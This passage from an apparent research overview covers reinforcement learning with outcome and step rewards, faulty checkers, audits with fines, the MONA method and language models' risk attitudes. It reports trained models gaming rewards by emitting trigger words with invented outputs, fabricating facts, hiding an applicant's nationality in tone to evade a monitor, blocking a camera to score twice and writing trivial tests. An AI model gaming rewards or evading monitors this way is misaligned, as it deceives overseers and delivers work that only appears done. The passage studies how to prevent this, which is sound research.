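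Adding up step scores makes such a task learnable, but it can reward the wrong policy. Emadi points out that a system with 99% accuracy at each of 100 steps gets 99 steps right on average, yet completes only about 37% of its attempts without an error. A second system that makes no errors in half of its attempts and gets 90 steps right in the rest averages only 95 correct steps. The first system therefore gets the higher summed score, although the second succeeds more often. Emadi suggests starting with the summed score, which is easier to learn from, and moving towards the all-or-nothing score as the system improves.

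### Learners that can try things

An online learner can choose its own attempts, which helps when coverage is the problem. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that needs on the order of C × H³/ε² attempts when total reward lies between 0 and 1. C measures how well the best possible mixture of data could cover every policy the learner might consider. A comparable algorithm that sees step rewards needs fewer attempts by a factor of at most about H, so having only a final reward increases the data needed by a similar factor for online and offline learners.

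Their theorem covers rewards that add up over the steps, and it does not make the lock easier to learn. A learner that tries combinations one by one needs about 512 attempts on average for 10 switches and about 537 million for 30. The lock can be described as a task with a single reward on the last step, but the state must then record the position of every earlier switch. There are 2^H such records, so C also grows exponentially with H.

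Chen and colleagues also show that giving only a single score can make even a two-step task hard to learn. In their example, the reward depends on d unknown numbers. A learner needs on the order of d²/ε² attempts if it receives a reward for each step, but the number grows exponentially with d if it receives only the total.

The learner also needs a record of what it did. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Zhuo and co-authors on learners that see their total reward but not the states and actions that led to it. In the worst case, these learners' losses grow exponentially with H, even though the total is the sum of the rewards for each step.

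### Early steps and late steps

Emadi studies how much we can learn about a particular step from the final result. In that model, each later step reduces the evidence of whether an earlier step was good or bad by a factor of η, so after H − t further steps the evidence about step t has shrunk in proportion to η^(H−t). With 10,000 test wafers, an initial signal of 0.2 and η = 0.85, the final test is informative about roughly the last 47 steps. Doubling the number of wafers adds only about four steps.

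Generating several continuations from the same point, as GRPO does with its groups of answers, helps only up to a limit. If the results have a correlation of 0.1, no number of continuations provides more evidence than 10 independent ones. Checkpoints help more, because each one gives the learner new evidence about the steps just before it. Emadi finds that checkpoints should be evenly spaced when all steps weaken the evidence equally, and otherwise closer together where it weakens fastest.

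Weak evidence about a step is sometimes harmless. If later steps repair most early mistakes, those mistakes have little effect on the result, and a designer who cares only about the result loses little by leaving them uncorrected. But with the lock, an early switch only seems unimportant while the later ones are random, because the attempt will almost certainly fail anyway. Once the later ones are right, the early switch matters a great deal. Emadi measures the evidence under a fixed policy, so the model doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

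### Worst cases and ordinary tasks

The lock is so hard partly because the data come from random choices. If the starting policy instead gets each of the 30 switches right 90% of the time, about one attempt in 24 opens the lock. A learner can then find a success quickly and make the actions that led to it more probable. The theorem remains true, but it doesn't describe a language model that can already solve some of its training problems. On problems the model never solves, a pass/fail score gives it nothing to learn from.

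The upper bounds show that some algorithm can learn from a certain amount of data, but a standard training method might not. Chen and colleagues' main algorithm requires an optimisation that they describe as computationally inefficient. The bounds also leave out constant factors, so a designer can't use H⁴/ε² to set a training budget.

Jia and colleagues infer that if step rewards work better in practice, the likely reason is a weakness in the algorithms rather than a lack of information in the final score. This is plausible where coverage is good. For language models trained token by token, their caveat about coverage weakens the inference, because the final score may contain too little information. According to the bounds, a single score is harder to learn from when coverage is poor, tasks are all-or-nothing or labels are very noisy, but only experiments can show how often these conditions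 occur in real training.

### Step rewards that leave the goal unchanged

A designer can also add step rewards that help the learner without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, as a rough guess of how promising it is. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra

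γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the weight on a reward that arrives one step later. This method is called potential-based shaping.

Suppose a task has three states, Start, Halfway and Done, and the discount factor γ is 1. Every move earns a reward of −1, and reaching Done adds 10. From Halfway, the learner can go on to Done or back to Start. One designer adds a bonus of 3 for each arrival at Halfway. Another gives Halfway a potential of 3 and the other two states a potential of 0.

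| | Original reward | With the bonus | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to Halfway | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Halfway to Start | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Halfway to Done | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Total for the direct route | 8 | 11 | 8 |
| Total with one detour back to Start | 6 | 12 | 6 |

Both designers reward the first correct move immediately. But with the bonus, each detour adds 1 to the total, so the best policy is to go back and forth for as long as possible. With the potential, going back takes away the 3 the learner gained, so the direct route remains best. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a 1998 report on a simulated bicycle whose designers rewarded it for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles around its starting point.

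The potential works because the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the potential of the last state minus that of the first. Every policy starts in the same place, so the first term makes no difference. The last term could make a difference, so *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that in tasks of finite length the designer must set the potential of every end state to zero. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the rewards, no other kind of bonus for moves between states is safe in every task.

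The ideal potential is the total reward that the best policy would still collect from each state, which is 8 at Start and 9 at Halfway. With this potential, the two correct moves earn 0 and the wrong one earns −2, so the learner needs to look only one step ahead and has no credit assignment problem. A designer who already knew these values would not need to train a learner.

Jia and colleagues analyse a practical substitute, which is to have an existing policy finish the task many times from each point and record how often it succeeds. The reward for a step is its advantage, meaning how much the step changes the chance of success. This in effect uses the existing policy's chance of success as the potential, and they prove that the method works with any policy.

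Rewarding each step by the chance of success, rather than by the change in that chance, can favor the worse path. Suppose one first move leads to a choice between certain success and certain failure, while another leads to a 90% chance of success whatever the next move is. A policy that chooses at random succeeds 50% of the time after the first option and 90% after the second. If each step's reward is this policy's chance of success, the best path totals 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and the worse one 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. If the reward is the change in that chance, which starts at 0.7, the best path totals 0.3 and the worse one 0.2, so the best path ranks higher.

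Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but it doesn't guarantee faster learning. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) describes an agent that must reach a goal without stepping into lava. The potential rises from −1 to 0 as the agent nears the goal. Lava ends the attempt, so its potential must also be 0. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava earns an extra 0.5, while a step forward earns at most 0.12. The extra rewards add up to the same amount whether the agent dies or succeeds, but a learner that has seen only a few steps may favor stepping into the lava. In tests on a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only marginal gains in learning speed, although the results were less sensitive to the scale of potential-based rewards than to the scale of ordinary bonuses.

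Potentials also differ from input pay that prescribes a method. Suppose there is also a shortcut from Start straight to Done, worth 9 in total, while the route through Halfway is worth 8. The bonus raises the old route to 11, so the learner never adopts the shortcut even if it finds it. The potential leaves the totals at 8 and 9. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several common algorithms, shaping has the same effect on learning as starting with different estimates of how good each action is. Later experience can therefore override the designer's guess.

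A landlord could do something similar by advancing the tenant 3 after planting and taking it back at the end of the season, whatever the outcome. A wage for planting, by contrast, makes planting worthwhile even if it adds nothing to the harvest. Paying that wage is a mistake if the landlord wants only the harvest and may be wrong about how to get it. But a designer who cares about the method itself, for instance because the shortcut involves deleting someone's files, needs a penalty that changes which policy is best, and a potential can't do that.

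## Training experiments with noisy rewards, rare penalties and step rewards

Developers often train language models on mathematics and programming with a checker, a program that compares an answer with a key or runs code against tests and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Checkers sometimes give 1 to a wrong answer (a false positive) or 0 to a correct one (a false negative). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of these mistakes. In one audit it cites, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key.

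The noise in the learning-theory examples left average rewards unchanged and only increased the number of trials needed, but a checker's mistakes change the averages. If a checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, a correct answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2, so the gap between them falls from 1 to 0.7. This gap, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, is called Youden's index, or J. When J is zero, the reward contains no information about correctness, and when J is negative, wrong answers earn more on average than correct ones.

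### Random mistakes

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems, using GRPO with eight attempts per problem and no KL penalty. They varied J by randomly flipping some of the test verdicts on these attempts. They ran each setting five times and measured accuracy on 594 other problems. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of those problems on the first attempt.

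| J | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

Accuracy rose whenever J was above zero, hardly moved at zero, and fell almost to nothing at −0.1. As long as J is above zero, more trials can make up for a checker's mistakes. By the earlier formula, a learner needs about 46 trials of each kind of answer to be reasonably sure which earns more if the checker flips 40% of its verdicts (J = 0.2), and about 190 if it flips 45%.

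The two settings with J = 0.3 suggest that false positives harm training more than false negatives do. Rad and colleagues link this to a result about how quickly errors die out late in training, but that result implies the opposite, because errors should die out faster when the checker never rejects a correct answer. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the scores explains the difference better. In their model, the speed of learning is proportional to J divided by that standard deviation. At an accuracy of 12.8%, the standard deviation is 0.19 if the checker accepts only 30% of correct answers, and 0.44 if it accepts every correct answer and 70% of wrong ones. The updates are therefore about 2.3 times as large with false negatives as with false positives. Above 50% accuracy, the updates would be larger with false positives.

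The same formula doesn't explain the collapse at J = −0.1. It implies that accuracy should at first have fallen about a fifteenth as fast as it rose with perfect rewards, but the model lost nearly all its ability in the same number of steps. Rad and colleagues suggest that the answers may have grown past the length limit and so automatically scored 0, which lowered J further. There are also many more ways to write a broken program than a working one.

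According to Rad and colleagues' theory, noise affects the speed of training but not the final accuracy, as long as J is above zero. Halving J roughly doubles the number of steps. The trial-counting formula gives at least four times as many trials for a given amount of noise, but their model uses average updates and so leaves out sampling error. The experiment can't confirm that the final accuracy is the same, because the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy ones were still behind.

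With a KL penalty, noisy rewards change the endpoint of training even in theory. Suppose a starting model answers correctly 20% of the time and the KL coefficient β is 0.25. With perfect rewards, the best policy under the penalty is correct 93% of the time. If J is 0.5, the difference in expected reward between correct and incorrect answers is halved, and the best policy is correct only 65% of the time, however long training lasts. A designer who knew J could restore the 93% by halving β.

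In most experiments on other models, training also tolerates random mistakes, but the exceptions are large. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Ang Lv and co-authors reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, so that only wrong answers to those questions earned anything. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. At 50%, where J is zero, the model didn't learn. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at only 30%, where J is 0.4. El Mansouri and co-authors found that random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 percentage points, depending largely on the model. They trained for a fixed time with a KL penalty and without the usual limit on how far one update can move the policy. Restoring that limit in a short test recovered about 6 points, so part of the loss may have come from the training method.

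An improvement after training doesn't prove that the reward was informative, either. Shao and co-authors trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on the same 500 problems rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Other model families improved little or got worse. One possible explanation is that the Qwen model had memorised the problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the result should lower confidence in conclusions about noisy rewards drawn from Qwen models and old mathematics problems. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.

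### Mistakes a system can learn to trigger

Real checkers often make the same mistake on every answer of a certain kind. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared such mistakes with random ones. They chose the task of adding and subtracting three to six long decimals because a program can check it perfectly. They then introduced known errors into the checker and trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps. At the start of training, the models answered 21% and 16% of questions correctly.

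| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

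An answer that contained "python" always earned 1, while an honest attempt initially earned 1 only about one time in five. The models learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output. When the rewarded word was "Certainly", they usually put it in front of an ordinary and mostly correct solution. But once nearly every answer earned 1, the reward no longer distinguished good arithmetic from bad, and accuracy stopped rising. A larger model, OLMo3-32B, behaved the same way.

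To find out what determines whether training plateaus or collapses, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 60 three-token phrases. The outcome depended mostly on how often the starting model used the phrase and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. When those answers were worse, a common phrase led to collapse, while a rare one tended to disappear before it did any damage. One instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the faulty checker did not harm it.

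J at the start of training does not predict these results. The researchers also tested a checker that rejected every answer in English. It accepted almost nothing at first, so J was close to zero, yet both models learned the arithmetic after a delay. The Qwen model switched to Chinese, and the OLMo model inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. With the "python" rule, the checker may make few mistakes at first, but once every answer contains the word, right and wrong answers both earn 1 and J is zero. Reducing the number of mistakes can even lower accuracy. When the researchers halved the range of approximate answers that the checker accepted, leaving only those on one side of the correct value, accuracy fell further, apparently because the models learned to give answers that were too high or too low.

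Grading errors like these don't average out, because the system can influence them. A fault that works only some of the time is less rewarding to exploit. When "python" earned an undeserved reward only half the time, the models didn't exploit it, probably because doing the arithmetic soon earned more reward.

Systems have found similar faults in real graders. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a language model judged the outputs, and 94% of the trained system's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. But systems don't exploit every systematic fault. Incomplete tests for a set of programming problems raised the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on other problems almost unchanged.

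Occasional use of a perfect checker helps less when the fault rewards bad work. Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect checker every tenth step prevented most of the loss from approximate answers and "Certainly". With "python", they had to use it every second step to prevent collapse, and the models usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct reasoning.

### The economics of fines

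A designer who can't check every answer carefully could check a few and penalise the bad ones heavily. Gary Becker studied the same choice in law enforcement in 1968, treating an offence as a gamble in which the offender pays a fine F with probability p. A risk-neutral offender cares only about the average fine, pF, so a 1% chance of a fine of 2,000 deters as well as a certain fine of 20. Inspections cost money and larger fines don't, so the cheapest policy is to inspect rarely and fine heavily.

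Risk aversion makes a rare, large fine a stronger deterrent than a certain, smaller fine with the same average. Suppose a person with square-root utility has an income of 100 and could gain 21 by breaking a rule. With a certain fine of 20, breaking the rule leaves 101, so it is worth doing. With a 20% chance of a fine of 100, average income is still 101, but average utility is 9.7, compared with 10 for obeying the rule, so the person obeys.

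Some people will still break the rule because they gain a lot by it, perhaps more than the harm they cause, and a rare, heavy fine exposes them to a large risk. In 1979 A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell counted that risk as a cost to society. They concluded that when people are risk-averse, enforcers may do better to catch more offenders and fine them less. The landlord's 9 units were the same kind of cost.

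If the average fine is 1 and p is the probability of being fined, the variance is (1 − p)/p, which is 4 when p is 20%, 19 when it is 5%, and 49 when it is 2%. The number of trials a learner needs grows in proportion to this variance, as does a person's risk premium, so Becker's conclusion might fail in training for a reason unrelated to risk aversion.

### Rare and frequent audits in training

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained small language models against a reward model of similar size and used two larger reward models to represent true quality. They used the economic term "rent" for any score that true quality doesn't justify.

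Even without audits, the experiment shows how serious distortion can be. After 600 training steps, the systems' scores from the small reward models had risen much more than their true quality. The share of the score gain not matched by a gain in quality was 41% to 43% for systems built on Qwen and 61% to 66% for those built on Llama. Quality levelled off instead of falling, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty.

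The training objective included no risk aversion, and how systems exploited the reward model depended on what it scored highly. One reward model gave high scores to confident detail, and systems trained on it made up facts about nonexistent laws, novels and towns in 97% to 100% of tests. Another gave high scores to displays of diligence, and systems trained on it left 67% to 98% of simple factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead.

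The audits used one pairing, a Qwen system with a Qwen reward model. Each answer had a fixed chance p of an audit. An audit replaced the reward model's score with the true-quality score. If the gap between the two scores was larger than a set tolerance, the audit also subtracted F times the excess. Wang and colleagues kept pF at 1 and trained three copies at each setting. They then asked two judge models from a different family how often the final system's answers were better than those it gave before reinforcement learning.

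| Chance of an audit (p) | Fine rate (F) | Audits during training | Judged win rate | Score gain not backed by quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0.666 | 41% |
| 2% | 50 | about 6,100 | 0.672 | 20% |
| 5% | 20 | about 15,400 | 0.709 | 21% |
| 20% | 5 | about 61,400 | 0.714 | 11% |

On average, the win rate rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in the chance of an audit, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.065. Most of the rise came between 2% and 5%. Raising the chance from 5% to 20% quadrupled the number of audits but added only 0.005 to the win rate, so a designer who pays for each audit would probably choose a chance near 5%.

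If people responded this way, Becker's model would imply that they enjoyed risk, since the rare, heavy fine deters a risk-averse offender more. Wang and colleagues instead attribute part of the effect to the variance of the training signal. The lowest advantage (an answer's reward minus the baseline) was −1.3 without audits, −7.5 with audits at 20%, and −28.7 with audits at 2%. A few fined answers therefore dominated the updates they appeared in. The average update may be right, but a large step in the wrong direction can do damage before later steps correct it.

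GRPO would limit these extremes, but it would also prevent a larger fine F from making up for a lower audit probability p. It divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so in a group of eight, a single fined answer can't have an advantage below about −2.6, however large the fine. A fine of 50 would then deter hardly more than a fine of 5.

The unbacked shares in the last column of the table are closer to Becker's prediction than the win rates are. Audits at 2% and 5% reduced the unbacked share about equally, from 41% to 20% and 21%. So rare, severe fines discouraged exploitation but hardly improved the answers. Becker's theory is about how many offences people commit, and doesn't imply that an offender who stops will do something useful instead. The unbacked shares are less independent evidence than the judges' verdicts, because they depend on the same quality scores that the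 audits fed into training.

More frequent audits also confound the comparison, because they put more accurate scores into training even without fines. On average, an answer loses p for each unit of unbacked score, plus 1 for each unit above the tolerance. The total loss per unit above the tolerance is 1.02 when p is 2% and 1.20 when p is 20%, so the average penalties aren't quite equal.

Wang and colleagues tested for this by running audits at 5% with no fines. The win rate was 0.680, a gain of 0.014 over no audits, compared with a gain of 0.043 when they added fines. So the fines produced most of the benefit at 5%. But they did not repeat the test at 20%, where the audits replaced four times as many scores. Replacing every score, with no fines, gave a win rate of 0.757. A straight line between the 5% and 100% results would put 20% audits without fines at about 0.692. By that estimate, more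 accurate scores would explain about half the difference between 2% and 20% audits. A deterrent effect from frequent, mild fines is therefore plausible, but its size is uncertain.

Targeting audits at suspicious answers produced about the same gain per audit as random audits at 5%. Wang and colleagues audited an answer whenever two reward models' scores for it differed by more than a fixed amount. The win rate reached 0.731, but the system's answers changed during training, so 8.2% of them were audited instead of the planned 5%. Slightly more answers than expected also fell just below the audit threshold. The system may have been learning to avoid audits, though the excess could be chance.

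### Step rewards after DeepSeek-R1

The horizon bounds gave designers a reason to score each step, and early results in mathematics were encouraging. In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and co-authors found that scoring steps and scoring final answers led to similar accuracy on school word problems, but scoring steps led to fewer reasoning mistakes. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and co-authors collected people's judgments of individual steps in solutions to harder problems. A reward model trained on these judgments picked out correct solutions more reliably than one trained on final answers. Picking from finished solutions is a mild test, however, because the system that writes them isn't being trained to raise the reward model's scores.

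The Chinese company DeepSeek chose outcome rewards for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. It trained the model with the GRPO algorithm, using simple rules to check the final answer. Many developers of open reasoning models followed. Gupta and Joshi consider rules a sound choice because they are hard to exploit. Rules that compare final answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, which slows training but rarely teaches a system anything harmful.

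Results since then support the worry about learned step scores. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers trained a system against a step-scoring model, then rephrased the system's answers. Rephrasing removed 43% of the gain in reward, so much of that gain had come from wording rather than logic. In another, by Agrawal and co-authors, a small model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71% to 31% when a step-scoring model supplied the reward. Data quality is also a problem, since by one estimate about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a widely used collection of step judgments, are wrong.

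Agrawal and co-authors avoided the exploitation by using the step-scoring model only when every attempt at a problem had failed. This is sensible because the learner gets no information from a pass/fail check on such problems, as with the 30-switch lock, so even an unreliable step score can help.

Models can exploit outcome rewards too. In a set of logic puzzles, the task was to find a general rule, but the checker tested only whether the answer classified the given examples correctly. One trained model listed the examples with their labels instead of stating a rule on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. The evidence since 2022 suggests that the extra information in step scores is worth less than theory implies if a learned model supplies the scores, because the system can learn to exploit that model at every step. It doesn't show that rewarding outcomes is always better.

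### Approving steps without rewarding their consequences

Even when step scores are accurate, a system can exploit them in a different way. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that come after it, so a system can learn to use an early step to make a later score easier to get. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking and propose MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") to prevent it. In MONA, each action earns its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later, but gets no credit for rewards from later steps.

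Suppose a coding system first writes tests and then writes a program that must pass them. Correct tests earn 0.1, however simple they are, and the program earns the fraction of tests it passes. The program passes 60% of the tests if they are thorough, for a total reward of 0.7, and all of them if they are trivial, for a total of 1.1, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours trivial tests. Under MONA, writing the tests earns 0.1 whether they are thorough or trivial, so training does not favour trivial ones. If the overseer values thorough tests even slightly more, the system learns to write them.

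Unlike potential-based shaping, MONA deliberately changes which policy is best, because the policy with the highest total reward may cheat. MONA is a form of input pay, justified by distortion in the outcome measure and not by risk.

Farquhar and colleagues trained a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the coding task, ten times with each method. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher on the tests the system wrote for itself, while MONA scored higher on good-quality hidden tests. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

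In a second task, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model did not mention nationality but conveyed it through the tone of the summary. It described the finances of an English applicant more doubtfully than those of a Welsh applicant with identical figures. Its decisions were more accurate than they could have been without that information. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decisions, and accuracy was about the best possible for a model that ignores nationality.

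The third task was a small grid game in which the agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera with one box can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from data that the original researchers released. The agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning behaved as intended in 7.7% of games, and in 91.5% it blocked the camera and scored twice. The MONA agent never did this and behaved as intended in 99.9% of games.

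### What MONA costs

How much performance MONA gives up depends on how well the overseer can judge a step in advance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if approval equals the total reward that the best policy would go on to collect, which is the ideal potential from the previous section. If approval instead reflects how well a human expert would do from each point, MONA does at least as well as the expert but may miss strategies that the expert doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Under MONA, an overseer would probably have disapproved of it.

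In the coding and loan tasks, the lower measured reward was no real loss, because the extra reward under ordinary training came from cheating. More would be lost in a task where the outcome measure is accurate but people don't understand the methods well, as in Prendergast's Armenian construction project. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could still expect to notice and correct most cheating. They intended it for more capable systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

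Heath tried to replace the perfect overseer in the grid game with a learned one. Two models predicted how likely each action was to lead to intended behaviour and to cheating, and the difference between the predictions served as approval. The best agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of games, because it usually failed to finish the task. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, while the original experiments used about a million, so it may not have learned enough to do the task or to cheat. The result therefore isn't a fair measure of how much MONA reduces performance.

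Looking at what happens after each step may make approval more accurate, but it can also bring the cheating back. Jia and colleagues check what happens by having an existing policy finish the task from each point. Farquhar and colleagues tried a similar method in the loan task, where they let a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the result as approval for the summary. The system again learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone, because the frozen copy responded to it. To prevent this, the overseer has to judge whether a step looks sensible without seeing its results, which loses some of the information that makes step rewards useful for learning.

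A designer can compromise by crediting each action with rewards from a few steps ahead. In the grid game, noisy approval made the agent fail unless it looked further ahead, but an agent that looked too far ahead learned to block the camera. Even with very noisy approval, looking ahead by some intermediate numbers of steps produced good performance without cheating. The researchers could find one of these settings because they already knew what cheating looked like in that game.

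MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. A coding system can still write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, and if the checker rewards this immediately, MONA reinforces it. The designer therefore has to make the steps short enough for an overseer to judge each one reliably, which gets harder as a system learns to do more in a single step.

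## Risk attitudes of trained language models

A trained model may have learned from human writing or later training to avoid gambles with money, even if its update rule was risk-neutral. If it also wanted money, it would need a risk premium to accept uncertain pay.

Researchers measure language models' risk attitudes much as economists measure people's. In 2002, Charles Holt and Susan Laury gave people a list of choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, with terms that changed from row to row. The row where a person switches from one lottery to the other shows how cautious they are. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, adapted the method for language models. In their basic test, a model chooses between a coin flip for 20 or 0 units of a game currency and a sure sum between 5 and 15 units. The flip is worth 10 units on average, so a risk-neutral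 model prefers it to a sure 9 but not to a sure 11. A model that accepts a sure 8 gives up 2 units on average to avoid the gamble.

### Twelve models choosing portfolios

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models from six developers to choose between two portfolios, given the expected return and standard deviation of each. The models had to answer with a single letter. Seven had downloadable weights, so the researchers could read the internal scores that set the probability of each letter. They asked the other five, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, the same questions many times and counted the answers.

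They assumed that a model values a portfolio at

μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the average return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. A positive β means risk aversion, and β corresponds roughly to r/2 in the linear contract model. All twelve estimates were positive, from 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Ministral-3-8B. According to the formula, a portfolio with an average return of 10% and a standard deviation of 20 points is worth a certain 8.7% to the Qwen model and a certain 4.5% to the Ministral model. Given a choice between 5% with a standard deviation of 10 and 10% with a standard deviation of 30, GPT-4o should usually pick the first and Claude 4.6 Sonnet the second.

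The models favoured any portfolio that was better on both counts, and they rarely preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. But when both portfolios were identical, nine of the twelve models put more than 95% of the probability on one answer letter, on average. Buchanan and Foster cancelled out this bias by asking each question in both orders. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than the other two also changed the odds of choosing one of those two over the other. The average score for Gemma 4, a Google model, corresponds to a change in these odds by a factor of about 15. So a model's ranking of two very different portfolios is fairly dependable, but the strength of its preference is not.

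Buchanan and Foster then fine-tuned a small Llama model, whose original β was about 0.009, towards targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045. On new questions, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. They say that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but each target is more than three of their reported standard errors from the estimate. The differences are still tiny in practice, so a developer can apparently set a model's risk attitude quite precisely for one kind of question.

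### Neutral about tokens, cautious about millions

The single-letter answers measure how a model chooses without working anything out. Mikaelson and colleagues found that more capable models with more room to calculate are often close to risk-neutral. On their scale, 9.5 is exactly neutral, because a neutral model switches between 9 and 10. The scores of OpenAI's full-size models rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The older models were closer to neutral when they were shown all the sure sums together or explained their reasoning before answering. Mikaelson and colleagues infer that newer models increasingly calculate the average payoff and choose the larger number, which would also explain why rewording the question affects them less.

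This neutrality doesn't extend to large sums of money. In another test, each gamble had even odds of paying half or one and a half times its average, and the average rose from $10 to $10 million.

| Model | Average given up to avoid the gamble, at $10 | At $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
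| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% |
| Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick | under 4% | under 4% |

The linear contract model, which assumes constant absolute risk aversion, doesn't fit this pattern. A worker who would give up 5% of the average payoff to avoid the $10 gamble has an r of about 0.04 per dollar, and would give up nearly half the average at $1,000 and at every larger stake. The language models' caution grows far more slowly with the stakes, so no single r fits them.

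Caution can also depend on who benefits. Kimi K3's switching point was 9.60 when it played for itself and 7.76 when it played for a person. Claude Opus 5's was 9.10 and 7.98, while GPT-5.6's was 9.50 in both cases. Telling a model that its winnings would determine something real, such as how many extra processors it received, usually made it more cautious. Of 20 statistically reliable shifts, 18 were towards the sure sum.

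### From lotteries to tasks

It isn't clear that any of these scores predict what a model does when it has a task to complete. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's answers about lotteries may not carry over to its behavior as an agent, and they leave it to future research to test whether the scores predict reward hacking. They tested only gambles with even odds, whereas the gambles that worry safety researchers often have a small chance of a very large gain or loss.

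Models that were risk-neutral in lotteries over game currency often became cautious in written scenarios where a low outcome would close a bridge or lead regulators to seize a bank. Small changes to the prompt hardly affected their answers in those scenarios, but had much more effect when the low outcome was just a smaller quantity, such as less revenue.

The same model can also show different risk attitudes in two lottery tests. Qwen3-8B was risk-averse in Buchanan and Foster's portfolios and almost neutral in the dollar gambles. Both results may be right, since the portfolios' returns varied far more relative to their averages than the gambles' payoffs did. Still, a developer who knew only one result would have had trouble predicting the other.

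*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) comes closer to a real task. It tested six language models on exam questions at different levels of risk and let them decline to answer. On difficult science questions with a high risk setting, one model's average score was −3.42 when the prompt left out the risk and −3.33 when it described the risk. A risk-averse person would probably have changed their behaviour more.

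Lottery tests are useful for comparing models under fixed conditions and for checking whether training has changed a model, but they are weak evidence about how an agent would respond to a contract.

### Making a model risk-averse on purpose

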